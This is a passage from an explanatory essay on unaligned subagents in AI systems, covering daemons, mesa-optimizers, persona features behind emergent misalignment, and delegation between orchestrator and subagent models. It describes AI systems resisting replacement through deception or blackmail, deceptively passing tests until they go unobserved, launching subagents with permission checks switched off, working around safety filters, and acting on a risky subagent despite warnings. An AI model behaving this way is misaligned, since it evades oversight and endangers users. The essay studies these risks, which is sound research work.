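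This is right if each 10% is a share of all the resources at that level. If every level instead increased the resources it already uses for security by a tenth, the total used for security would also rise by a tenth. How fast the required resources grow depends on whether the defences at one level also have to cover the defences below. In the table, each agent has ten subagents, and doing the work with no defences takes 1 unit of resources.

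| Subagents on the lowest level | Levels | Each level adds 10% of the original work | Each level adds 10% to everything below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 1 million | 6 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

In both columns the overhead keeps rising as the agent grows, so no fixed multiple covers agents of every size. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a well-defended agent can be nearly as efficient as an undefended one, however large they get. It is a much smaller problem in practice, because even with a trillion subagents on the lowest level, the defended agent needs only two or three times the resources of an undefended one. One commenter on the post similarly thought the overhead was quite unlikely to be bad enough to create an unrecoverable problem for people today.

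Taylor wasn't sure how realistic this picture is. Human societies have conflicts at every level partly because people had goals before anyone organized them into cities and nations. An agent that makes its own subagents can at least choose some of their goals.

### All the way down, or not at all

The same commenter thought it relatively plausible that Taylor's chain of takeovers never ends and that it is "daemons all the way down". A sophisticated daemon might accept this, because on average it gains as much by taking over others as it loses when its own daemons take over. It would worry mainly about other daemons that cheat by building immune systems, which let them take over their parents without being taken over themselves. But immune systems take resources, and if competition inside the agent is fierce enough, daemons without them will win.

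Daemons could offset their losses in this way, but people couldn't, because human values would be at the top of the tree, where subagents could take over from them but they wouldn't gain by taking over other agents. The commenter expected the agent to pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, with no large share for values like ours. In that case the orthogonality thesis would probably be false, since the most efficient agents would all have much the same goal. People might still get something by cooperating with one another and refusing to build such an agent until they had confirmed that the daemons would give them enough in return. The commenter called this kind of trade "radically confusing".

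Another commenter, who pointed out that the visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, thought it more likely that a well-constructed mind doesn't develop sophisticated daemons. The commenter added that many powerful optimization algorithms aren't best understood as creating other optimizers, and dismissed the idea that daemons cause psychological disorders as mostly speculation.

The visual system may be too convenient an example here, because it has little opportunity to affect its own future influence. Parts of the mind that do have that opportunity are more plausible daemons. For instance, someone who believes that other people can't be trusted may avoid anyone who could show them otherwise, so the belief survives. Such a belief probably doesn't have a goal, but its effects help it persist, unlike those of an optical illusion.

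"Well-constructed" also needs a definition other than "free of daemons". Two of the conditions on Arbital's list, weak optimization and a narrow range of solutions, would each work. Around 2016 Arbital judged the optimization in all existing systems weak enough, though perhaps no one could know that it was. It gave neural networks with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons as an example of a range that is probably narrow enough. But an agent that meets either condition gives up some ways of solving problems. Demski and Garrabrant expect any agent facing a hard enough problem to need an open-ended search at some point, and a maximally efficient agent would use one whenever doing so was worthwhile.

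### Which ideal, and which kind of unaligned

*Ideal agent*, a reference page on the concept, says there won't be a single ideal agent. For example, an agent may be ideal among all those a computer could run, or only among those that run in polynomial time. Taylor's two posts reach different answers largely because they are about different ideals.

In the strongest sense, an ideal agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Such an agent could break most codes at once, because the key usually follows from the coded messages and a little knowledge of the language. It would also know *y*₀ from the definition of the hash function, so it would have no reason to simulate B. No agent that is part of the world could be like this because, as Demski and Garrabrant stress, its model of the world has to fit inside the world.

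Unlimited computing power wouldn't by itself protect an agent from unaligned subagents. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, considers every possible program, discards those that don't fit the data so far, and gives each remaining program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. *Open question* treats daemons as a real problem for this method. One of the programs might simulate a universe in which a civilization evolves, realizes that somebody is using the program's outputs as predictions, and predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve its purposes. Suppose only two programs fit the data: an honest one of 120 bits and the civilization's, which is 110 bits. The civilization's program gets 1,024 times as much weight as the honest one, or 99.9% of the total. If it were 130 bits long, it would get only 0.1%.

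Some people doubt that a civilization would bother, because it would have to compete for influence with many others that want different things. But if that discouraged the others, a civilization that did try would have a great deal of influence. Taylor's argument doesn't help here, because Solomonoff induction computes all of the civilization's thoughts but uses only what its programs predict.

| What makes the agent ideal | Whether B's advice can cost it anything |
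|---|---|
| It knows every logical consequence of what it knows | No, and it has no need of B |
| It knows everything its subagents compute, and what follows from it | No, because it can ignore the message |
| It has unlimited computing power but sees only its parts' outputs | Yes |
| It makes the best use of limited resources | Probably, either in treacherous advice or in the cost of defences |

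The choice of test for "unaligned" matters most in the second row. B is unaligned by the same-goal test because it wants a treacherous rocket. It is also unaligned by the intent test if it tries to trick A into building one, even though it can't succeed. It isn't unaligned by the loss test, because A builds *y*₀ whatever B wants. Under the growth test, making B cleverer changes nothing as long as A still learns everything B computes, but giving B a way to act without A's permission could change a lot.

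In the last row, B is unaligned by all four tests if it deliberately gets a treacherous rocket past A. It may still be worth consulting, since in the toy model A scores 1 with B's help and almost certainly 0 without it. People who ran an unaligned AI to solve their mathematical problems, as in Taylor's comparison, would also be in this row. They would be better off than A in one respect, because a correct proof is correct whatever the AI wanted, while a rocket that reaches Neptune may still have the wrong robots on board.

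## Whether training produces unaligned parts inside a model

Taylor's agent A knew that it was consulting B, but people who train a neural network know much less about what they will get. They choose an objective, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which may be billions of numbers, until the network scores well on that objective. If training produced an agent with its own goal, nobody would have decided to create that agent.

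### The whole model or a part of it

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that it represents explicitly. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Similarly, training gives a network that recognizes photographs weights that produce few errors, but the network itself usually doesn't search for anything.

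A network could also learn to plan, by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. The training algorithm and the network would then both be optimizers, and the network would be called a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere, like the program that looked for red things instead of doors. They are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network has learned what the training objective is but pursues it only as a means to its own objective.

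"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a mesa-optimizer is the whole neural network, "and not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". This confused one reader, who thought that an algorithm that training finds to solve its task sounded very much like an emergent subagent. One of the paper's authors replied that a mesa-optimizer is "sub" to gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, only in a loose sense, because it is the model that gradient descent produces and not a component of gradient descent. The author added that people who hear of emergent subagents tend to imagine part of a model turning into an agent, and correctly infer that this is very unlikely because it's unclear why it would help the model do well in training. In the author's view, it is much clearer why mesa-optimization would help, since searching for good answers is often a good way to get them.

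Another commenter didn't see why it would be very unlikely for part of a system to become an agent. The commenter argued that a system developing in something like an evolutionary landscape could settle into various states that contain subagents, as well as into mesa-optimization.

Evolution produces selfish parts, such as cancers, but cancers spread by copying themselves, regardless of the effect on the animal. Gradient descent doesn't copy parts of a network. It changes each weight in the direction that would have improved the whole network's score, so it tends to weaken any part that lowers the score to gain influence. However, it doesn't tend to weaken a part whose goal makes no difference during training. A part can also improve the score because its goal is narrower than the whole network's, as with the stair-designer. So even if training doesn't favour selfish parts, some part might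 still be an agent with the wrong goal.

The exchange also shows that an estimate of the risk can depend heavily on how "subagent" is defined. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a training run has a 30% chance of producing a model that plans for the wrong goal, and a 1% chance of producing a model in which only a part does. Ana counts anything the developers create as their subagent, so she puts the risk of an unaligned subagent at 31%. Ben counts only parts of a model, so he puts it at 1%.

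### The smallest circuit

*Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit (network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can be a daemon, an agent with its own goals. If it never can, developers might be able to avoid daemons by penalizing unnecessary computation.

In a 2018 post, Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon, meaning an unaligned subagent. Suppose a circuit that predicts the weather contains a daemon that decides each day whether to predict honestly, and so far it always has. If the forecast takes 900 gates and the decision takes 100, we could remove the decision and have the circuit always predict honestly. The new circuit would predict equally well with 900 gates instead of 1,000 and couldn't switch to dishonest predictions, so the original wasn't the smallest.

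The obvious general proof of this would give a recipe for turning any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller one that doesn't. But somebody could scramble the circuit cryptographically, so that no efficient recipe could separate the 900 useful gates from the other 100. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show that it exists without giving an efficient way to build it. Christiano considered the lack of a clear definition of a daemon an even more serious difficulty.

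Some tasks also seem to require an agent. One commenter described a circuit that runs whatever program it receives, for a fixed number of steps. If the program simulates a person, even the smallest circuit for this task does too. Christiano expected that a proof would have to exclude tasks like this.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

Wei Dai pointed out a different problem, again using human evolution as the example. People have simple goals, such as eating tasty food and making friends, because working out how to have as many descendants as possible would take too much thought. The smallest circuit that reproduced as successfully as people might have such goals too, and it would keep pursuing them in places where they no longer helped it reproduce.

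Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. If training rewards X, an upstream daemon pursues something that leads to X, and a downstream daemon pursues something that results from X.

For example, suppose a company trains a network to choose conference halls that guests will like. The network might learn to want central halls because guests in the training data liked them. It would then be an upstream daemon, and would choose central halls even in a city where the centre is unbearably noisy. Or the network might want to stay in use, and choose good halls because the company replaces networks that choose bad ones. It would then be a downstream daemon, and would choose well even in the noisy city, until it found a way to stay in use without choosing halls that guests like.

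The argument about wasted gates applies only to downstream daemons, since only they need to reason their way to doing the job. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely. He also thought they were much easier to deal with, because developers can test a network in a wider range of situations. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass every test and wait for an opportunity nobody will notice. By the intent test, it becomes unaligned as soon as it starts trying to deceive its makers, whereas the network that likes central halls never becomes unaligned.

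Dai remarked that MIRI seemed much more concerned about upstream daemons. Christiano replied that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve, and that without this second step it is hard to be so pessimistic about testing. Dai thought there was another reason for pessimism, because developers whose network fails a test may not know how to fix it, and a less careful project may overtake them in the meantime. Christiano also acknowledged that the distinction between upstream and downstream daemons isn't clean and that real cases could be a complicated mixture.

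### A circuit that learns

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit that performs a task might produce a deceptive model. Suppose the task is to classify a photograph after seeing some labelled examples, which can be of almost anything. A circuit could store the answers, but if each one takes 50 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, storing them takes fewer gates only when there are fewer than 20,000. If the examples are varied enough, the smallest circuit will probably contain a learning algorithm.

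This algorithm searches for a model and then runs it. The circuit as a whole does no unnecessary computation, but the quickest search may not find the quickest model, and the model it finds may be deceptive. The argument therefore requires that learning be the most efficient method for some set of tasks, and that it produce a deceptive model for at least one of them.

One commenter objected to the condition that the smallest circuit would use learning. People use machine learning because they can't write down good rules for recognizing a cat, but the smallest circuit could contain such rules even if nobody knows them. Hubinger replied that for some large sets of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, it is hard to see what would beat a search. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It shows that if the smallest circuit for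 a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task can be deceptive too. The reverse is trivially true, so the two questions have the same answer, but the proof leaves both open.

Developers don't train the smallest circuits. Christiano noted that almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity, meaning short programs, and a short program can still run for a very long time. Hubinger thinks favouring simplicity is more dangerous than favouring small circuits, because the simplest program for a complex task may be a powerful optimizer with a simple goal, and most simple goals aren't what anyone wanted.

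### Personas that researchers can turn up and down

Experiments on language models have since found something that looks like an unaligned part. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training) a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning the company's GPT-4o model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

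To find out what had changed inside these models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into directions called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased after the fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each one, adding more of the feature while the model wrote, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named one of these the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

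Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a nasty character because strengthening it makes bad advice more likely, and the character's other habits come with it. The change was easy to reverse. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time.

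In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona before any bad fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion weights processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same, the difference in the model's activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas,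 and the directions of these differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. This is good evidence that the persona causes the misalignment, at least in this model. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit in the fine-tuning data, so it may have blocked much more than a persona.

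On paper, we can divide a model into friendly and hostile personas in endless ways, and the mathematics of Lee and colleagues gives no reason to prefer one. These steering experiments provide a reason, because they let researchers change a particular part and see what happens.

### Whether a persona is a subagent

A direction can make a model's answers more villainous without having a goal. To count as a reactive planner, a persona would have to adapt its behaviour to its circumstances and bring about something it favours. Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues, and Nadaf tested whether the persona affects the model's answers, not whether it plans.

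Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona from the finished model's weights, and none worked. In the clearest case, about 97% of the pattern formed again in the directions that the edit had cleared. If many weights contribute to a pattern, the remaining ones may be enough to restore it, so this result isn't necessarily a sign of a part planning to defend itself. It does complicate Chin and colleagues' distinction, under which a part is only a subsystem if its owner can change its goal at will, because researchers can easily turn the persona up or down while the model is running but can't yet reliably delete it.

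If a persona were trying to keep control of a model, we might expect it to persist from one reply to the next. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this. Three models played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful Assistant. In long conversations, the models drifted away from the Assistant when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its nature, but mostly stayed close to it when users wanted help with code.

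The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had shifted since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that how Assistant-like a model is depends mainly on the latest message, not on how Assistant-like it was before. This looks much more like a model responding to cues than a persona taking control. The evidence isn't decisive, because the user's message depends on the earlier conversation, and a persona that could plan might influence what the user says next.

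A model can move away from the Assistant without becoming misaligned. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Still, keeping a model's activity near its usual level on this scale reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in tests where prompts assigned the model a dangerous role, without lowering its scores on tests of ability.

### Voices in a model's reasoning

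*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the commenter's suggestion that training could favour subagents. It compared how ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, handled 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' text was much more like a conversation, with questions, disagreements and changes of approach, even after the researchers adjusted for its length.

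Kim and colleagues also trained a small model to solve puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. After 40 steps of training, the model was working through possibilities mechanically. By step 120, another AI model used as a judge identified two personas in the trained model's reasoning. One was methodical and the other preferred to experiment, and they referred to themselves as "we". By step 250, the model solved about 58% of the puzzles, up from almost none.

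The conversational style seems to help. When Kim and colleagues strengthened a feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a different model, the share of puzzles the model solved rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. So training can favour something like a division into parts because the whole model does better with it. The mesa-optimization paper treated this kind of reason as missing.

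It is much less clear that these parts are agents. The judge sorted the model's text without examining whether separate processes had produced it, and a single writer can produce a dialogue. The judge was reasonably good at sorting text, correctly attributing 82% of the words in transcripts of human debates. But those debates had two speakers, so that accuracy doesn't show that the model's text also came from separate sources.

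We could apply Garrabrant's definition by treating each voice's lines as its choices and the finished reasoning as what the two voices jointly produce. The voices would then be subagents of the reasoner, as football players are subagents of a team. Neither shows any sign of being unaligned with the reasoner, since both seem to be trying to solve the puzzle. Changes of perspective also became less frequent after about step 160, as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them. A part protecting its own influence would presumably have resisted this.

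### What is behind the Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a general explanation of these findings in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a response strengthens whatever kind of character would give it. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into code probably isn't a decent assistant. But including the flaws isn't a sign of malice if the user asked for them, and fine-tuning on the same code then doesn't make a model broadly misaligned.

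Giving insecure code an innocent purpose doesn't always protect a model from misalignment, at least not a model of the size Nadaf tested. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf presented the same code as teaching material, 4.5% to 8.0% were.

The account is also a reason not to trust what a model says about its goals. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued the sentence by saying that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that training had given it to the model. More likely, the model chose a secret goal that an AI in a story might have.

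The characters a model plays may not fully explain its behavior. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Another view, called the masked shoggoth after a monster in horror fiction, is that the model has its own agency and plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands. If the second view is right, it would be a mistake to search for an unaligned part inside the model, because the unaligned agent would be the whole model, with the Assistant as only a part of it.

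## Subagents in AI systems that delegate work

Engineers use "subagent" for a running instance of a model that another model has given part of a task. The charity's hall-finder is one. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code can also start subagents, each with its own instructions and permissions. Many AI products are built with separate parts like these, whereas researchers need careful experiments to find a separate part inside a language model.

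Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe any such agent by four things. The charity's assistant might fill them in like this.

| | What it settles | For the hall-finder |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The objective, and what counts as success | Find the cheapest hall with 200 seats |
| Context | What the subagent knows about the task | The city and the date |
| Tools | What the subagent can do | Search listings, but not pay |
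| Model | Which model does the work | A small, cheap one |

In this system, the coordinating model, or orchestrator, can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. To delegate, it fills in the four parts, and the software starts a subagent that sees only that instruction and context and can use only those tools. The subagent returns a summary of its result, any files it made, and error messages if it failed. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the system solved 80.0% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, on the first attempt. The best of the other systems tested with that model solved 66.1%.

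The definitions of "subagent" that differ on whether rocks and memes count cause little trouble here, because an instance plans, its choices are part of what the whole system does, and anyone with the log can count the instances. Researchers can also change one of the four parts and run the task again to see what happens, which nobody could do with Emmy's subroutines.

A subagent's goal depends not only on its instruction but also on the habits, and perhaps preferences, that its model acquired in training. An orchestrator can't edit those, so it can only choose a different model.

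### Hidden information and hidden action

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, applies the economists' framework of principals and agents to AI systems that delegate work. It relies on the premises that a subagent has information the orchestrator lacks and that its goals may differ from the orchestrator's.

The premise about knowledge is well supported. Each subagent has its own prompt and reads its own documents. An orchestrator can take in only so much text at once, so it can't read everything its subagents have read, and there would be little point in delegating if it did. It also can't work out a subagent's reasons from billions of weights, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents for businesses, treats this gap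 in knowledge as an advantage, because the orchestrator receives only a short summary of a subagent's exploration, which keeps the orchestrator's costs down.

Economists divide the resulting problems into two kinds. In hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something about itself before the deal that the principal doesn't, like a seller who knows that a used car is bad. In hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal can't see what the agent does after the deal. Either problem can cause agency loss, the shortfall on which the loss test is based.

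Rauba and colleagues apply this framework to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. A subagent that quietly departs from its task is a case of hidden action, while one that behaves well so that people will trust it with more later is hiding information about what kind of agent it is. They admit that the line between the two is less clear than in economics, because it's hard to say what the contract between two language models would be.

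The premise about goals has less evidence behind it. The paper relies largely on simulations in which a model learned, for example, that somebody was about to replace it, and some models then deceived or blackmailed people. Those results are alarming, but we can infer little from them about an instance that exists for two minutes to look up halls. The paper itself describes the case in which the principal is also a language model as forward-looking.

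### The gold mine

In the worked example, an employer owns a gold mine and hires a worker who can't work anywhere else. A good find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two thirds if the worker digs hard and one third otherwise. Digging hard costs the worker the equivalent of $10. The employer can see what the worker finds but not how hard the worker digs.

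With a fixed wage the worker gains nothing by digging hard, so the employer may as well pay the lowest wage allowed, which is zero. Now let the employer pay a bonus *w* for a good find. Digging hard is then worth (2/3)*w* − 10 to the worker and slacking is worth (1/3)*w*, so the worker digs hard if

(1/3)*w* ≥ 10,

which means a bonus of at least $30. The paper puts the minimum at $100, but that would be correct only if hard digging cost the worker about $33. The correction makes the bonus look even better.

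| Arrangement | Effort | Employer's average profit | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of $0 | Low | $1,000 | $490 |
| Bonus of $100 | High | $1,433 | $57 |
| Bonus of $30 | High | $1,480 | $10 |
| Employer can see the digging and pays $10 for it | High | $1,490 | $0 |

The worker wants the same things in every row. A $30 bonus removes nearly all of the loss without making the worker care about gold. By the loss test, then, the worker goes from badly unaligned to barely unaligned because someone else's finances changed.

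It is less clear what could serve as the bonus for a language model. The employer can design the contract because everyone knows that workers like money and would rather not dig. Nobody knows what reward would influence a hall-finder, or whether it is averse to effort. In reply to a related objection, Rauba and colleagues argue that it is more natural to treat models as maximizers than to treat people that way, because developers train models to optimize an objective. But training is over by the time the orchestrator delegates a task, and the orchestrator can't give the subagent the rewards used in training.

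Agency loss is also hard to measure except in examples where every number is given. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) offers a measure for a proxy, such as a language model that bids in an auction on somebody's behalf. It proves that the most a principal can gain by misdescribing its wishes to the proxy equals the proxy's "within-range regret", which is how much worse the proxy's action is than the best action that some description would have led it to take.

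For instance, the charity might value the central hall at 10 and the older hall at 7, after accounting for price. It describes its wishes honestly, and the hall-finder returns the older hall. If the charity would have got the central hall by pretending not to care about money, the regret is 3, the amount it would have gained by lying. This suggests testing a subagent by exaggerating and seeing whether the results improve. But the test misses cases where no description would make the hall-finder return the central hall. Its regret is then zero and it counts as loyal within its range, even though the charity still ends up with the older hall. The loss test would count that loss of 3 if the hall-finder's preferences were the reason for it.

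### Offering points to a model

Some models respond to stated incentives much as the miner does. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) describes a game in which each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. If that agent looks, it loses *k* points and gives up an easy 0.35 points from a question of its own.

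In the most controlled version, a script plays the partner, and the team succeeds exactly when the model looks. Success is worth 1 point in total, of which the model receives a share α. Looking therefore pays the model only if

α > 0.35 + *k*.

If looking costs 0.10 and the model's share is 0.40, the model loses 0.05 by looking, although the two agents together would gain 0.55.

Malenfant ran 3,015 such decisions with each of five models. Three switched close to the predicted point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked when looking would lose it 0.05, looked 68.9% of the time when it would break even, and always looked when it would gain 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases in which it lost points by looking. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it hadn't misunderstood them. Models that looked at a loss sometimes explained that keeping the partner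 away from the unsafe option mattered more.

In the full game, without the script, Fable 5 looked in 55.6% of episodes when looking carried no penalty, but in only 5.6% when the penalty was 0.15, well below the level at which cooperation stopped being worthwhile for the pair. These results don't support calling Fable 5 the generous one.

It is also debatable which behaviour is the aligned one. Sol followed its stated payoff and the team failed, while Fable 5 ignored its stated payoff and the team succeeded. Points in a prompt are a kind of instruction about what to value, so the experiment shows that some models follow such instructions very precisely, not that they had selfish wishes beforehand. This is fairly good news for engineers, because an orchestrator that can induce selfishness by stating the wrong payoff can presumably remove it by stating a better one.

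### A subagent that wasn't told

Most failures of delegation are probably more ordinary than this. For example, the charity tells its assistant that some guests use wheelchairs, the assistant doesn't pass this on, and the hall-finder returns a hall with steps. Whether the hall-finder is unaligned depends on what it would have done if it had been told.

| Hall-finder's goal | Without the fact | With the fact |
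|---|---|---|
| The cheapest hall that suits the guests | Hall with steps | Accessible hall |
| The cheapest hall, whatever the guests need | Hall with steps | Hall with steps |

When a subagent chooses the wrong hall, the log can look the same whether it lacked a fact or had a different goal. Someone can tell which by adding the missing fact and running the task again. If the subagent then changes its choice, it had the right goal and only lacked context. Christiano would call it aligned, as he does an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that its employer prefers them to oranges. If the subagent makes the same choice even with the missing fact, it has a different goal.

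Two things complicate the check. A language model told only to find the cheapest hall may well allow for wheelchairs once it is told about them, because it can guess what people want a hall for, and its goal is then broader than its instruction. Also, a subagent that cared about the guests would have some reason to ask about them, or at least to report that it hadn't been told who was coming. Failing to ask is weak evidence that it doesn't care, though the model may just be poor. *The Harness Effect* scored the reliability of delegation at 0.85 and 0.86 for the two strongest models it tested, and at 0.42 to 0.45 for fast, cheap ones.

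A subagent's report can also omit context. If the hall-finder sees steps in a photograph but leaves them out of its summary, the assistant will book the hall without knowing about them.

### When a misunderstanding counts as misalignment

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define misalignment differently in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*. They examine failed runs for a decisive error, a step at which a different action would have led to success. They call the error misalignment if the agent chose what it did because it looked best by the agent's general idea of what is wanted, when its role called for something else.

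One possible explanation is that training gives a model a single broad notion of being helpful, which a short role description does little to change. An agent assigned to check a proof strictly would then behave much like one assigned to write it. If the two agents choose the same action in 95% of the situations where their roles require different ones, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases.

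Ye and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to supply what the role description leaves out. It reads the record of a run, identifies the agent and step at fault, and suggests a correction. They tested it on teams of agents that a coordinator had set up automatically. These are the average gains on four benchmarks for a team running on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then.

| What the team received | Average gain in percentage points |
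|---|---|
| Another try | 0.2 |
| General advice | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o's own review of the run | 0.5 |
| The trained model's diagnosis | 7.1 |

The diagnosis helped most on competition mathematics, where the team went from solving 7 of 30 problems to solving 12. It helped even though, on a separate set of failures, the small model identified the right agent only 61% of the time and the right step 33% of the time.

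This is decent evidence that specific feedback helps more than extra computation, but much weaker evidence about goals. Being told exactly what went wrong would help an agent that had been pursuing the wrong goal, but it would help just as much if the agent had the right goal and misunderstood its job. Ye and colleagues interpret a failure that the diagnosis repairs as a sign of missing evidence, and one that it doesn't repair as a likely sign of missing ability. Neither is a wrong goal in the ordinary sense. By their definition, even the hall-finder whose goal was to suit the guests could be misaligned if it fell back on a general guess about what guests need.

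Their results also include a large drop in accuracy that needn't involve disloyalty by any agent. GPT-4o correctly answered 82.4% of a set of physics problems on its own and 61.8% as a team.

### A coordinator that nobody can see

In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) studied the coordinator instead of the subagents. Each of 365 runs put five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a group. Some groups had an acknowledged leader and some had no leader. In the rest, a hidden coordinator edited the group's messages, and the others received the edited versions as policy updates from the system. Half of the conditions also gave every agent a long set of ethical principles.

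In 180 runs, the agents discussed a scenario in which an automated building manager made increasingly coercive demands. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words and falls with the number of sexual words. Among groups with the ethical principles, those with a hidden coordinator scored about one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader. Private monologue made up 43.7% of hidden coordinators' actions, compared with 21.5% of visible leaders' actions.

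The index measures less than its name implies, and Fukui cautions that these "internal states" are keyword measures, not clinical ones. The hidden coordinator's prompt also said that the other members didn't know about it, so it had an obvious reason to keep quiet in public. The effect on the other agents is more interesting, since nobody had told them about the coordinator. They spent 11.2% of their actions on monologue, compared with 6.1% in groups with no leader. But they were also reading edited messages, which alone may explain the difference.

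In the other 185 runs, the groups reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of the runs. The keyword method registered at least one error found in each of those 125 runs, whoever was in charge. This is weak evidence, because the method also registered a hit in all 60 runs without planted errors. But words connected with the two technical errors were several times more common when the errors were present, so the agents probably noticed them. Fukui concludes that tests of output alone can miss distortions inside a group. That may be true, but this experiment doesn't show that the distortion would have mattered to a user.

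### One subagent in four

A more direct test is to give a subagent a bad goal and watch what the orchestrator does. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) did this with tasks in which one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three were aligned with the user. The risky subagent either ignored a danger in the task, followed an attack that was part of the scenario, or sought authority for itself. When another subagent contradicted the risky subagent's response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average.

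Because the researchers assigned the goals, the figure doesn't measure how often subagents acquire such goals in ordinary use. But it does give reason to doubt that three good subagents will cancel out a bad one. In these systems, there was often a warning, and the orchestrator went ahead anyway. An engineer might reasonably worry less about the average subagent and more about how the orchestrator handles disagreement.

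### What Anthropic has reported

Developers see far more delegation than outside researchers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes what the company found when it monitored its own use of the model. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents with permission checks switched off. These cases, together with others in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

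Like the digger without stop code, these subagents had the right task but lacked a safeguard. The low figure comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own model and includes only behaviour that monitoring detected. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated audit has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios", so the figure is more reassuring about common behaviour than about what large groups of agents might do.

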